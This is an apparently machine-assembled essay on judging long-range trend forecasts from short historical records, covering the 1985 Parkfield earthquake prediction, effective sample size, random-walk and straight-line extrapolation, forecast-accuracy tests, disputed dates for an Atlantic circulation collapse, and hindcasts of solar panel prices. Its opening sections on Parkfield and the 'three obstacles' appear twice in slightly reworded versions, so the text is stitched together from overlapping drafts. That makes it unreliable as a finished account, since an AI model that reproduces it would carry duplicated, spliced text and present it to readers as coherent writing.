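# Judging long-range trend forecasts made from short historical records

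## Why is a long-range forecast hard to judge when the record is short?

A long-range trend forecast extends the past behavior of some process years or decades ahead. Seismologists forecast earthquakes this way, climate scientists forecast global temperature, energy analysts forecast the price of solar panels, and AI researchers have begun to forecast the abilities of AI systems. People act on such forecasts long before anyone can check them, so they need some other way to tell a good one from a bad one, which is hardest when the historical record is short. An earthquake forecast from California illustrates the difficulty well, because its date has passed and seismologists have argued over it ever since.

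### The Parkfield forecast

Parkfield is a small settlement on the San Andreas fault, about 170 miles south of San Francisco. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The gaps between them were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, an average of about 22. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, by the US Geological Survey (USGS) seismologists Bakun and Lindh (1985), argued that the same patch of fault had failed each time, in earthquakes of similar size and mechanism, and that the next was due in January 1988. Its 95 percent interval, the range that should contain the true date 95 times in 100, extended 5.2 years either side of that date, so it ended in early 1993.

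Bakun and Lindh numbered the earthquakes and fitted a straight line to their dates: date = 21.7 × number + 1836.2. For the seventh earthquake, the line gives 1988.1. They left the fifth earthquake, in 1934, out of the fit because it had come a decade too early for the pattern.

Bakun and Lindh's reason for this came from a physical model, which computes how a system evolves from laws and measured processes, though scientists fit some of its parameters to data. In the Parkfield model, the fault loads at a steady 2.8 cm a year and each earthquake releases 60 cm of slip, which gives a wait of 21.4 years between earthquakes. In this model, the fault must fail when stress reaches a fixed threshold, but a nearby shock can set it off sooner, so an earthquake can come early but never late. They suggested that a magnitude 5 foreshock had set off the 1934 earthquake early.

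Sources differ on how likely the forecast Parkfield earthquake was. The USGS announcement, *Studies Forecasting Moderate Earthquake Near Parkfield, Calif. Receive Official Endorsement* (1985), gives the chance of an earthquake between 1985 and 1993 as "over 90 percent", and a later USGS account gives 95 percent. But a note at the back of Bakun and Lindh's paper describes the significance of the 95 percent calculation as "extremely limited", because it rests on five dates and fitting a line to them uses up two degrees of freedom. The same note cites a separate analysis that put the chance at 67 percent.

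No such earthquake had occurred by 1993. A magnitude 6.0 earthquake occurred on September 28, 2004 (USGS, *September 28, 2004—M 6.0 earthquake captured*), 38 years after the last one and more than eleven years after the forecast window had closed.

Even then, experts disagreed about whether the forecast had succeeded. The California Integrated Seismic Network, which runs the state's earthquake monitoring, wrote in *Comparison with the forecast* that the timing "clearly failed" but that the right section of fault broke, at about the right size. NASA Earth Observatory went further and counted the magnitude and behaviour as fulfilling the prediction. Jackson and Kagan (2006) disagreed in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*. They argued that the earthquake differed in character from the predicted one, and that something like it was to be expected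 under a simple null hypothesis (the default assumption that nothing special is going on). They have a point about character, since the 2004 rupture ran from southeast to northwest, the reverse of its three predecessors, and had no foreshock. None of them defends the forecast's timing, which was the part it stated precisely.

### Three obstacles

The Parkfield forecast was hard to judge because the outcome came too late to help, the record contained few independent trials, and the forecasters chose their method after seeing those trials.

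How long it takes to check a forecast depends on its horizon, or how far ahead it reaches. In 1985 the Parkfield earthquake forecast had a horizon of three years to its central date and eight to the end of its window. California and the USGS each had to commit $1 million at the start of that period to begin installing instruments in the area. By the end of it, the forecasting method was out of date. The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC), the federal panel that had endorsed the forecast, set up a working group to review it, and NEPEC's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, 1993 and Beyond* (1993) notes that seismologists would by then have used a more sophisticated technique with different uncertainties. The problem is worse for a forecast for 2050, which has a much longer horizon. Long horizons are also why anyone who wants to score long-range forecasts, as Luke Muehlhauser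 did in a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has to find ones made decades ago.

One way to avoid the wait is a hindcast, a forecast of a past period made only with data available before it. A seismologist in 1923 who added the average gap between earthquakes so far to the date of the last one would have forecast the next for late 1943, but it came in 1934. The same rule applied after the 1934 earthquake gives 1953, but the next one came in 1966. The two forecasts missed by more than nine years and nearly thirteen years, both well outside a margin of 5.2 years.

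But six earthquakes allow only a handful of such tests, and because the tests reuse most of the same dates, their effective sample size (the number of independent observations they are worth) is even smaller. With so few tests, it is hard to measure coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a method's stated intervals. If a forecaster issues a hundred 95 percent intervals and ninety-four outcomes fall inside them, coverage is 94 percent, close to the stated rate. At Parkfield there was only one interval, and the outcome fell outside it. Well-calibrated 95 percent intervals miss one time in twenty, so this miss is evidence against the method, but it isn't conclusive.

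Based on the numbers below, I think the late choice of method did more damage than either of these, and it is harder to see.

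## Why is a long-range forecast hard to judge when the record is short?

A long-range trend forecast extends the past behavior of some process years or decades ahead. Seismologists forecast earthquakes this way, climate scientists forecast global temperature, energy analysts forecast the price of solar panels, and AI researchers have begun to forecast the abilities of AI systems. People act on such forecasts long before anyone can check them, so they need some way to tell good forecasts from bad ones in the meantime. This is hardest when the historical record is short. An earthquake forecast from California illustrates the difficulty well, because its date has passed and seismologists have argued over it ever since.

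### The Parkfield forecast

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck Parkfield, California, a small settlement on the San Andreas fault, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The gaps between them were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, an average of about 22. Bakun and Lindh (1985), two seismologists at the US Geological Survey, argued in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* that the same patch of fault had broken each time, in earthquakes of similar size and mechanism, and that the next was due in January 1988. Their 95 percent interval, the range that should contain the true date 95 times in 100, extended 5.2 years either side of that date, so it ended in early 1993.

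Bakun and Lindh numbered the earthquakes and fitted a straight line to their dates: date = 21.7 × number + 1836.2. The line gives 1988.1 for the seventh earthquake. They left the fifth earthquake, in 1934, out of the fit because it came a decade too early for the pattern.

Bakun and Lindh based their reasoning on a physical model, which computes how a system evolves from laws and measured processes, though scientists fit some of its parameters to data. In the Parkfield model, the fault loads at a steady 2.8 cm a year and each earthquake releases 60 cm of slip, which gives a wait of 21.4 years. The modeled fault must fail when stress reaches a fixed threshold, so an earthquake can't come late, but a nearby shock can trigger one early. Bakun and Lindh suggested that a magnitude 5 foreshock had done so in 1934.

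Published estimates of the chance of a Parkfield earthquake between 1985 and 1993 differ. USGS's *Studies Forecasting Moderate Earthquake Near Parkfield, Calif. Receive Official Endorsement* (1985) gives it as "over 90 percent", and a later USGS account gives 95 percent. But according to a note at the back of Bakun and Lindh's own paper, the 95 percent calculation has "extremely limited" significance because it fits a line, which has two parameters, to only five dates. The same note cites a separate analysis that put the chance at 67 percent.

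The window closed without an earthquake. USGS's *September 28, 2004—M 6.0 earthquake captured* records one of magnitude 6.0 on that date, which was 38 years after the previous one and more than eleven years after the window closed.

Even after the 2004 Parkfield earthquake, experts disagreed about whether the 1985 prediction had succeeded. The California Integrated Seismic Network (CISN), a partnership of agencies that monitors the state's earthquakes, concedes in *Comparison with the forecast* that the timing "clearly failed" but notes that the right section of fault broke, at about the right size. NASA Earth Observatory went further and counted the magnitude and behaviour as fulfilling the prediction. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argued that the earthquake differed in character from the predicted one,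 and that something like it was to be expected under a simple null hypothesis (the default assumption that nothing special is going on). They have a point about character, since the 2004 rupture ran from southeast to northwest, the reverse of its three predecessors, and had no foreshock. None of them defends the forecast's timing, which it had stated precisely.

### Three obstacles

The Parkfield forecast was hard to judge because the outcome came too late to help, the record held few independent trials, and the forecasters had chosen their method after seeing those trials.

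How long it takes to check a forecast depends on its horizon, which is how far ahead it reaches. In 1985 the Parkfield forecast had a horizon of three years to its central date and eight to the end of its window. The state of California and USGS each had to commit $1 million at the beginning of that period to start installing instruments in the area. By the end of it the method was out of date. The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC), the federal panel that had endorsed the forecast, set up a working group to review it, and NEPEC's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, 1993 and Beyond* (1993) notes that seismologists would by then have used a more sophisticated technique with different uncertainties. A forecast for 2050 has the same problem over a period several times as long. Long horizons are also why anyone who wants to score long-range forecasts, as Luke Muehlhauser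 did in a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has to find ones made decades ago.

One way to avoid the wait is to make a hindcast, which forecasts a past period using only data that would have been available before it. A seismologist in 1923 who added the average gap between earthquakes so far to the date of the last one would have predicted the next for late 1943, but it came in 1934. After the 1934 earthquake, the same rule would have predicted 1953, but the next one came in 1966. The errors of more than nine years and nearly thirteen years are both well outside a margin of 5.2 years.

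But six earthquakes allow only a handful of such tests, and because the tests reuse most of the same dates, their effective sample size (the number of independent observations they are worth) is even smaller. This makes it hard to estimate a method's coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside its stated intervals. If a forecaster issues a hundred 95 percent intervals and ninety-four of them contain the outcome, the coverage is 94 percent, close to the stated rate. Parkfield supplied only one interval and one outcome, which fell outside it. Well-calibrated 95 percent intervals miss one time in twenty, so this miss is evidence against the method but doesn't prove it unreliable.

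Choosing the method after seeing the data probably did the most damage. Data are out-of-sample when they played no part in building, tuning or choosing the forecasting method. The 2004 earthquake was out-of-sample for the 1985 forecast, but the 1934 earthquake was not. Bakun and Lindh dropped the 1934 earthquake from their regression, but they knew its date and shaped the rule "early but never late" to accommodate it. They had started with a simpler model, in which the wait is proportional to the slip in the previous earthquake. They adjusted it because similar slips in 1922 and 1934 had led to waits of 12 and 32 years, which the model could not explain.

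Without the adjustment, the same regression on all six dates puts the next earthquake at 1983, give or take 17 years. Leaving out the 1934 earthquake cut that margin by more than two-thirds. The wider window would have ended around 2000 and also missed the earthquake, though by only five years. Savage's main complaint in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993) was that the forecast took no account of "less-contrived" explanations that kept the 1934 earthquake in. NEPEC's working group largely agreed. It concluded that the choice of model had let the forecasters ignore 1934, and that they should have included the chance that the model was wrong.

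The choice of Parkfield itself also makes the forecast hard to judge, because California has many stretches of fault, and among enough of them one will have evenly spaced earthquakes by chance. Kagan (1997), in *Statistical Aspects of Parkfield Earthquake Sequence and Parkfield Prediction Experiment*, tested whether earthquakes that strike at random times could have produced the sequence, and could not decisively reject that possibility. He found that a pattern as regular as Parkfield's was likely to turn up by chance if seismologists had picked it out of the catalogues because it was regular. He added that the experiment could not settle the question for many decades.

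### Cycles and trends

Earthquakes at Parkfield repeat, and so does the rise and fall of sunspots, which has about two dozen completed cycles on record. After each earthquake or cycle, a forecaster can check whether the rule worked. Global warming, the falling cost of a technology and the growing ability of AI systems are trends with no completed cycles. The record of each is a single unfinished path, about seven years long for AI capability, and measuring it more often adds detail but not another trial. Suppose the price of some device has halved every four years for twelve years. A curve that keeps halving and a curve that is about to flatten may fit those twelve years equally well, and the record contains no earlier flattening from which to estimate how likely one is.

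A short record can also make a trend look faster or slower than it is. Climate scientists separate the forced response, the part of a change that outside drivers cause, from internal variability, the fluctuation that the system produces by itself. Warming from greenhouse gases is a forced response, while the extra warmth of an El Niño year, when heat comes up out of the Pacific, is internal variability. If the forced part is 0.02 °C a year and natural swings can push any one year 0.15 °C up or down, the forced warming over five years comes to 0.1 °C, which the swings can easily hide or double. Over fifty years it comes to 1 °C, much more than the swings. Forecasters with only five years of data need other evidence, such as other trends of the same kind or a physical model that can generate artificial histories.

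The two kinds of process can be hard to tell apart. The last three gaps between Parkfield earthquakes were 12, 32 and 38 years. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, discuss a proposal that the great California earthquakes of 1857 and 1906 have affected the timing at Parkfield ever since, which should make the gaps longer over time. The proposal fits the last two gaps but does not explain the 12-year one. If it is right, the average of past gaps is the wrong basis for a forecast, because counting cycles is only safe while the process behind them stays the same. A 2026 workshop report from SCEC, the Statewide California Earthquake Center, supports the idea of recurring Parkfield earthquakes but also points to changing intervals between them.

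### What an early judgement can establish

Judging a forecast before its date can mean ruling it out, ranking it against rivals, or checking whether its stated uncertainty is honest.

A forecast can be ruled out early if its assumptions can be tested before its outcome is known. The Parkfield model assumed that every earthquake released the same stress on the same patch of fault. Survey measurements showed that the ground had moved by different amounts in 1934 and 1966, and NEPEC concluded in 1993, eleven years before the earthquake occurred, that the assumptions did not hold. A forecast can also be ruled out when its deadline passes. Savage pointed out that everyone in 1985 knew the earthquake had not happened yet, so a latest date would have suited the case better than a window with two ends. That date passed in October 1991. Even when a model is wrong, a related belief may be sound. NEPEC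 still regarded Parkfield as the most likely place in the United States to record a moderate earthquake, and the 2004 earthquake did occur in the middle of the instruments there.

Ranking forecasts requires a reference forecast, a simple or established one that a new forecast must outperform. For Parkfield, Bakun and Lindh supplied one in their note. It assumes that earthquakes occur at random, once every 21.9 years on average, regardless of when the last one occurred. The chance of at least one earthquake in the 8.2 years to spring 1993 is then 1 − exp(−8.2/21.9), or 31 percent.

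To compare forecasts of 31, 67 and 95 percent, forecasters use a proper scoring rule, which gives them the best score, on average, when they state the probability they believe. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A seismologist who believed 67 percent could expect a score of 0.22 by saying so and 0.30 by announcing 95 percent. When 1993 ended without the earthquake, the three forecasts scored 0.10, 0.45 and 0.90, so the reference forecast of 31 percent did best. But a forecast that earthquakes at Parkfield were impossible would have scored a perfect zero, which shows that rankings based on one outcome can mislead.

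The 2004 earthquake also did not settle which forecast was right. According to NEPEC, most estimates in 1993 put the chance of an earthquake at about 10 percent a year, while Kagan's null hypothesis implied less than 1 percent. A first earthquake in the twelfth year is only about three and a half times as probable at 10 percent a year as at 1 percent.

Checking the stated uncertainty requires less data, and at Parkfield it would have been the most useful check. Someone who gave equal weight to the 95 percent forecast and the random one would have announced a probability of 63 percent, close to the 67 percent that stayed in the note. CISN, using later methods and all seven earthquakes, puts the standard deviation of the gaps at 0.44 of the mean, which makes a wait of 38 years unremarkable. The record already gave reason to suspect such a wide spread in 1985, when two of the five known gaps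 differed from the average by more than 5.2 years. Both trace back to the one early earthquake of 1934, so perhaps they count as a single surprise, but one surprise in five gaps is still far more than the one in twenty that a 95 percent forecast implies.

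## How much evidence does a short record hold?

The Parkfield record contains six earthquakes, and so five gaps between them. The evidence in a trend record is harder to count, because the same 30 years can appear as 30 yearly values, 360 monthly values or about 11,000 daily values. For a long-range forecast, the number of useful observations is usually far smaller than any of these.

### Overlapping windows

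Suppose an analyst has 30 yearly changes in some quantity and wants to know how far it tends to move in ten years. A ten-year window can start in any of the first 21 years, so the analyst can calculate 21 ten-year changes. But neighbouring windows share nine of their ten years, and only three windows fit into the record without overlapping.

Averaging all 21 windows is slightly worse than averaging the three separate ones. If the yearly changes are independent and each has variance s², a ten-year change has variance 10s², and the average of three separate ones has a third of that, or 3.3s². In the average of 21 windows, the years in the middle of the record count ten times and the first and last years count once. This uneven weighting raises the variance to 4.0s², the same as averaging 2.5 independent outcomes. Overlap helps a little if the analyst is estimating the spread of ten-year changes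 instead of their average. For normally distributed changes with a known average, the 21 windows are then worth about 3.5 independent ones.

Hindcasts overlap in the same way. If a forecaster makes a ten-year hindcast from every start year, one bad year, such as a financial crash, can add to the error of up to ten hindcasts in a row, so ten consecutive misses may all come from a single unexpected event.

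### Correlation between years

Yearly values can also repeat one another without any overlap, because warm years tend to follow warm years and booms tend to last. Suppose that values one year apart have correlation r, values two years apart have correlation r², and so on. The mean of n independent values has variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single value. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …), which adds up to (1 + r)/(1 − r). The effective sample size is therefore

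n(1 − r)/(1 + r).

With 30 years of data and r = 0.8, the effective sample size is 30 × 0.2/1.8, or about 3.3, so the standard error of the mean is three times as large as it would be for 30 independent years. The formula assumes that the record is much longer than the correlation lasts, which is only roughly true here. Adding up the correlations exactly gives 3.9 instead.

Measuring more often barely changes the result. If the correlation between values a year apart is 0.8, the correlation between values a month apart is about 0.98, and the formula again gives an effective sample size of 3.3 for 360 monthly values.

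The analyst also has to estimate r from the same short record. With 30 values and a true r of 0.8, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.11. An error of that size greatly changes the effective sample size, which would be 5.3 at r = 0.7 and 1.6 at r = 0.9. Estimates of r from short records also tend to be too low, here by about 0.1 on average, so analysts are more likely to overstate their evidence than to understate it.

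### Two ways to extend a trend

An effective sample size describes how precisely a record can estimate an average. A forecaster also needs to know how errors grow with the forecast horizon, which depends on how the effects of a shock change over time.

In a random walk with drift, nothing undoes a shock. Each year the series moves by a constant average step, the drift, plus a random shock with variance s². After T observed steps, the natural estimate of the drift is the total change divided by T. The shocks in that total have variance Ts², so the estimate has variance s²/T. To forecast h steps ahead, the forecaster adds h times the estimated drift to the last value. Two errors follow. The h future shocks contribute a variance of hs², and the mistake in the drift, repeated h times, contributes h² × s²/T. The future shocks are independent of the past ones, so the variances add:

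forecast error variance = s²(h + h²/T).

The second term, the variance that comes from not knowing the drift, makes up h/(T + h) of the total. That share is a third when the forecast reaches half as far ahead as the record reaches back, half when h = T, and two-thirds when h = 2T. A doubling time is another way to state a drift, so the doubling times that researchers publish for AI systems have the same weakness.

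The usual alternative is a straight line plus independent noise. In that model a shock lasts one year and the series then returns to the line. For a line fitted by least squares to the same T + 1 points, with noise variance σ², the forecast error variance is

σ²[1 + 1/(T + 1) + 12(h + T/2)²/(T(T + 1)(T + 2))].

The three terms come from the noise in the future observation, the uncertainty in the line's height and the uncertainty in its slope. Straight-line forecasts have such narrow error ranges partly because future shocks don't accumulate in this model, and partly because the variance of the estimated slope, 12σ²/(T(T + 1)(T + 2)), shrinks roughly as 1/T³, while the variance of the random walk's estimated drift shrinks only as 1/T.

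Consider the device whose price has halved every four years for twelve years. Suppose that price is measured in halvings and that a typical yearly shock, s, is 0.15 of a halving, or about 11 percent. If the shocks accumulate as a random walk, a line fitted to the thirteen yearly prices will have a residual variance that averages s², so the analyst will set σ² equal to s². Twelve years ahead, the random walk's variance is 24s² and the line's is 2.9s². If the last price is on the line, both models forecast that a price of $100 will fall to $12.50. The random walk's 95 percent interval runs from $4.60 to $34, and the line's from $8.90 to $17.60.

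In principle, an analyst can tell the models apart by the correlation between successive yearly changes. With a straight line plus noise, an unusually high price raises one year's change and lowers the next, so the correlation is −0.5, compared with zero for a random walk. But twelve changes give a standard error of about 0.29, so even −0.5 is less than two standard errors from zero. The noise around a real trend also usually lasts more than a year. If it has a year-to-year correlation of 0.8, successive changes have a correlation of only −0.1, and the analyst would need about 400 changes for that to be two standard errors from zero. Better tests use the values as well as the changes, but they also have little power with a few dozen observations.

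So the choice between a $9 interval and a $29 one must depend on something outside the record, such as a reason to expect the price to return to its old path after a shock. Without such a reason, I think the wider interval is more defensible, though even it assumes that the drift never changes.

### Allowing for unknown persistence

Economists face this problem when they forecast growth over decades. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, offer a way to build an interval without first deciding how long shocks last. They use past growth rates, such as quarterly growth in US income per person from 1947 to 2014, to forecast average growth over a later period.

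Müller and Watson first reduce about 270 quarterly values to their mean and twelve weighted averages, whose weights follow cosine waves. The first wave completes half a cycle over the whole record and the twelfth completes six, so the averages keep swings that last about eleven years or more. Müller and Watson drop faster movements because these usually hold little information about the next few decades, and a model that fits them well can be badly wrong about slow changes. *Estimation and Model Selection in Factor Models with Long Memory* (2026), which applies the cosine weights to temperatures from 308 weather stations, explains that the resulting averages are uncorrelated, or nearly so, for both short-lived and permanent shocks. An analyst can therefore treat them as roughly separate pieces of evidence.

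Each average combines many observations, so its distribution is approximately normal. If Müller and Watson knew how persistent the growth rate was, they could calculate the interval directly. In the simplest case, where shocks to growth soon fade, the error variance for average growth over h periods is s²(1/h + 1/T), with s² adjusted for short-lived correlation. Total growth is h times average growth, so its error variance is h² times as large. That gives s²(h + h²/T), which is the random walk formula again.

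A number, d, describes how persistent shocks to income growth are, but its true value is unknown. At d = 0, shocks to growth soon fade, and at d = 1, the growth rate is a random walk. When d is negative, the level of income tends to return to a straight trend. Values from −0.4 to 0.2 all fit the US income data reasonably well, so 68 years of data don't settle whether income returns to its trend after a shock. These values lead to different forecasts. Because the record ends soon after the recession of 2008–09, d = −0.4 implies faster growth than average while income catches up with its old path. Positive values imply slower growth and a wider forecast interval.

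Müller and Watson next average over d, giving equal weight to every value from −0.4 to 1. For a forecast half as long as the record, this produces 90 percent intervals that contain the outcome 90 percent of the time on average, but only 81 percent of the time for the least favourable value of d. They therefore widen the intervals until coverage is at least 90 percent for every model in a broader family, including models in which average growth slowly wanders. As a result, the intervals are often wider than they need to be, with coverage averaging 94 percent over the original range of d.

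Diebold (2014), in *Discussion of Mueller and Watson*, credits Müller and Watson's method with removing the effects of errors in modeling fast movements and accounting for uncertainty about slow ones. The method improves on choosing one model and ignoring uncertainty about that choice, but its guarantee covers only the family of models that Müller and Watson considered. It would fail if a single rare disaster dominated the forecast period. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found a version of the method reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years for some variables, but nothing they tried was well calibrated at 50 years.

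### Testing which forecast is more accurate

A forecaster might compare two models' hindcasts and keep the more accurate model, rather than derive an interval from one model. The standard test takes the difference between the two models' squared errors at each date, averages these differences, and divides the average by its standard error. If the result is larger than chance would easily produce, the forecaster rejects the hypothesis that the models are equally accurate.

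Clark and McCracken (2001), in *Evaluating Direct Multi-Step Forecasts*, examined this test for linear models in which the larger model has all the smaller one's variables plus some extras. They found that if the extra variables are useless, the models' true errors are identical, and the test statistic no longer follows the normal curve from which researchers usually take their thresholds. They also found that forecasts several steps ahead have overlapping errors, so the test needs a standard error that allows for the correlation between them. At long horizons, researchers have to estimate that correlation from very few separate outcomes.

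Clark and McCracken simulated artificial histories that resembled US economic growth, with 100 quarters for fitting the models and 40 for testing them. The extra variable in the larger model was useless by construction, so a test at the 10 percent level should have rejected equal accuracy in 10 percent of the histories. With the usual thresholds, it did so in about 4 percent for forecasts one or two quarters ahead and in 16.1 percent for forecasts twelve quarters ahead. The 40 test quarters contain 29 twelve-quarter forecasts, of which at most three cover periods that don't overlap.

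Bootstrapping gave better thresholds. It resamples a fitted model's errors to create many histories in which the extra variable has no effect, which shows how large the test statistic gets by chance. This largely corrected the rate of false alarms. But in histories where the extra variable was useful, the corrected test detected it only 49.8 percent of the time at one quarter ahead and 18.3 percent at twelve. Correcting the thresholds for long-range comparisons therefore avoids the excess of false winners that the usual thresholds produce, but misses most of the real ones.

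More data would help, but the amounts needed are very large. According to Clark and McCracken, the normal thresholds are reliable only when the forecast horizon is fairly short and the test period is less than about a tenth as long as the fitting period, so five years of test forecasts would require another 50 years of earlier data. *A Comparison of Some Out-of-sample Tests of Predictability in Iterated Multi-step-ahead Forecasts* recommends concentrating on short horizons, where the tests have most power. That is sensible for choosing an inflation model, but the model that best forecasts next quarter may not be the best one for forecasting 2050.

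### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

All the calculations so far measure sampling error, the uncertainty that remains when the model is right and the data are limited. A dispute about the Atlantic Ocean shows that sampling error can be a small part of the total uncertainty.

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. Climate scientists worry that warming and fresh meltwater could push it past a tipping point, after which it would collapse. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) estimated when this would happen. Instruments have monitored the circulation continuously only since 2004, so the researchers used monthly sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in. Their measure, called a fingerprint, was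 the temperature in a region south of Greenland minus twice the global average.

They modelled this fingerprint, X, with the equation

dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ)dt + σdB,

where A and m are constants, dB is random noise and σ sets its size. While λ is negative, the circulation has a stable state and returns to it after a disturbance. As λ rises toward zero, the return becomes slower. The fingerprint then varies more widely, and each month resembles the previous one more closely. At zero the stable state disappears. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assumed that λ was constant until some date, for which 1924 fitted best, and has risen in a straight line since then. One method of fitting the model had λ reach zero in 2057 and another in 2065. To find the uncertainty, they simulated 1,000 histories from the fitted model and estimated the date again from each, which gave a 95 percent interval of 2037 to 2109.

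That interval depends on the model being right, because the same model generated every simulated history. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen acknowledge that other mechanisms would make the uncertainty larger. Their own checks also suggest larger uncertainty. They subtracted twice the global average because this best matched a more direct estimate of the circulation for 1957–2004. Subtracting the average only once, as earlier researchers had done, moves the estimated collapse to 2123, which is outside the original interval.

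Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the second method on 10,000 artificial histories from a system that cannot tip. The method gave a collapse date every time, because it assumes a tipping point and estimates only its date. They also tried it on a simple two-variable model of the AMOC, which can collapse but does not follow the equation above exactly. The estimated dates were too early, even though the fit looked about as good as it had for the real data. The good fit that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen cite is therefore weak evidence for their date.

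The critics also questioned how much independent evidence the record contains. In the fitted model, disturbances before 1924 fade with a characteristic time of about four months. By the continuous version of the effective sample size formula, the 54 years from 1870 to 1924 would hold about 84 independent values. But in climate models, the AMOC varies most strongly over periods of 5 to 100 years. If the characteristic time were ten years, the same 54 years would hold fewer than three independent values, and a slow natural swing could easily be mistaken for the approach of a tipping point.

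The temperature data are another problem. Ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century, and researchers have filled the gaps using methods that can smooth out variation. Variance rises as real measurements replace the filled-in values, and rising variance is one of the signs of an approaching collapse. When Ben-Yami and colleagues calculated the same fingerprint from another temperature dataset, the estimated date moved to the 3000s. When they also used other fingerprints, the dates extended beyond the year 4700. In some cases, nearly a quarter of the estimates from 200 alternative versions of one dataset showed the AMOC never collapsing. These shifts are much larger than the original 72-year interval.

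Ben-Yami and colleagues still think that researchers can detect a loss of stability, because this requires only evidence that disturbances now fade more slowly than they used to, not a model of the future or an assumption that the pressure on the AMOC will keep rising in a straight line. I find this distinction persuasive, though the weaker claim has critics too. *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2023) criticized an earlier study by Niklas Boers, one of Ben-Yami's co-authors, that had found warning signals in eight fingerprints. It traced rises in variance in all eight to growing data coverage, and argued that two had the wrong sign. Another reason for caution comes from a climate model in which Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found signals up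 to 250 years before a simulated collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

Other researchers have kept looking for both dates and warnings. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) used a reconstruction that combines ocean measurements with a model, and put the average estimate at 2050, with an 80 percent interval of 2037 to 2064. This is close to Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's date, but the paper allows that the similarity may be a coincidence, and its method likewise extends a weakening trend to zero. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, used a physical quantity, the fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, and concluded that the AMOC is heading for a tipping point. They also found that when they applied the usual statistical signals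 to a simulated collapse, the results depended on which years they analysed. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point*, reached a similar conclusion about the AMOC's direction. Three of the four critics of tipping dates co-wrote that paper.

Researchers still disagree about whether the AMOC has weakened. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) disputes that it has. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (2026), van Westen and Dijkstra cite a northward shift of the Gulf Stream in satellite data from 1993 to 2024 as indirect evidence that it has. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) questions whether the collapses in climate simulations are true jumps between two stable states or only a passing response. This matters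 because Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's date depends on there being a stable state to lose.

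## What can be learned by forecasting the past?

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen got their interval from histories their own model generated. A hindcast is a harder test, because it scores forecasts against what happened. Space-weather forecasters at NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, have hindcast 19 sunspot cycles, and AI researchers have begun to hindcast AI capability. People who study technology costs and national economies have run thousands of hindcasts.

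### The procedure

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses hindcasts to test forecasts of technology costs. One of its records contains 34 yearly solar panel prices. To run a rolling hindcast on this record, an analyst cuts it after the sixth year and sets aside the later prices. The five yearly changes between the first six prices give an average rate of change and a typical deviation from that rate. The analyst extends the sixth price at the average rate through the 28 later years, then compares each forecast with the real price. Farmer and Lafond measured the error as the difference between the logarithms of the two prices, so a forecast of double the real price counts the same whether a panel costs $100 or $1.

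Next the analyst moves the cut forward a year, refits the model to the latest five changes and makes 27 forecasts. Repeating this until only one year is left to forecast gives 28 + 27 + … + 1 = 406 forecasts from a single record, though they overlap heavily.

The analyst must also decide how much of the past to use. A rolling sample keeps a fixed number of recent years and drops the oldest as the cut moves forward, while a recursive sample keeps everything up to the cut. Estimates from short samples adjust faster when a trend shifts, but they are noisier. Farmer and Lafond tried samples of 4 to 16 changes and found that errors shrank as the sample grew, roughly as they would if each technology improved at a constant rate. They still used five changes for their main test because a short sample leaves more years to forecast.

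### How the future gets in

An analyst who runs a hindcast already knows what happened next, and that knowledge can affect every step.

Hindsight can enter a hindcast through the data. Statistical agencies often revise economic figures long after first publishing them, so a hindcast from 1975 that uses today's figures for 1974 relies on information nobody had in 1975. To avoid this, Clark, a Federal Reserve economist, tested models of US output, prices and interest rates on real-time data, the figures as they stood at each date. Lunsford and West, whose first forecasts start from about 1918, had only the latest version of each series.

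A hindcast also stops being an out-of-sample test if an analyst tries several values of a setting and keeps the one with the smallest hindcast errors. Choosing the setting again at each cut, using only the data before it, would prevent this, but short records often contain too little data to do so.

The start date can also have a large effect on the forecast. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the solar price fell by about 10 percent a year from 1980 to 2013. Measured from a 1956 price that they also mention, it fell by an average of about 13 percent a year. Extending the first rate from 2013 to 2030 gives 15 cents a watt, and extending the second gives 8 cents. An analyst who starts in 1980 because the line looks straightest from there has used the later prices to choose the start date. A fixed rule, such as always using the latest five changes, prevents this.

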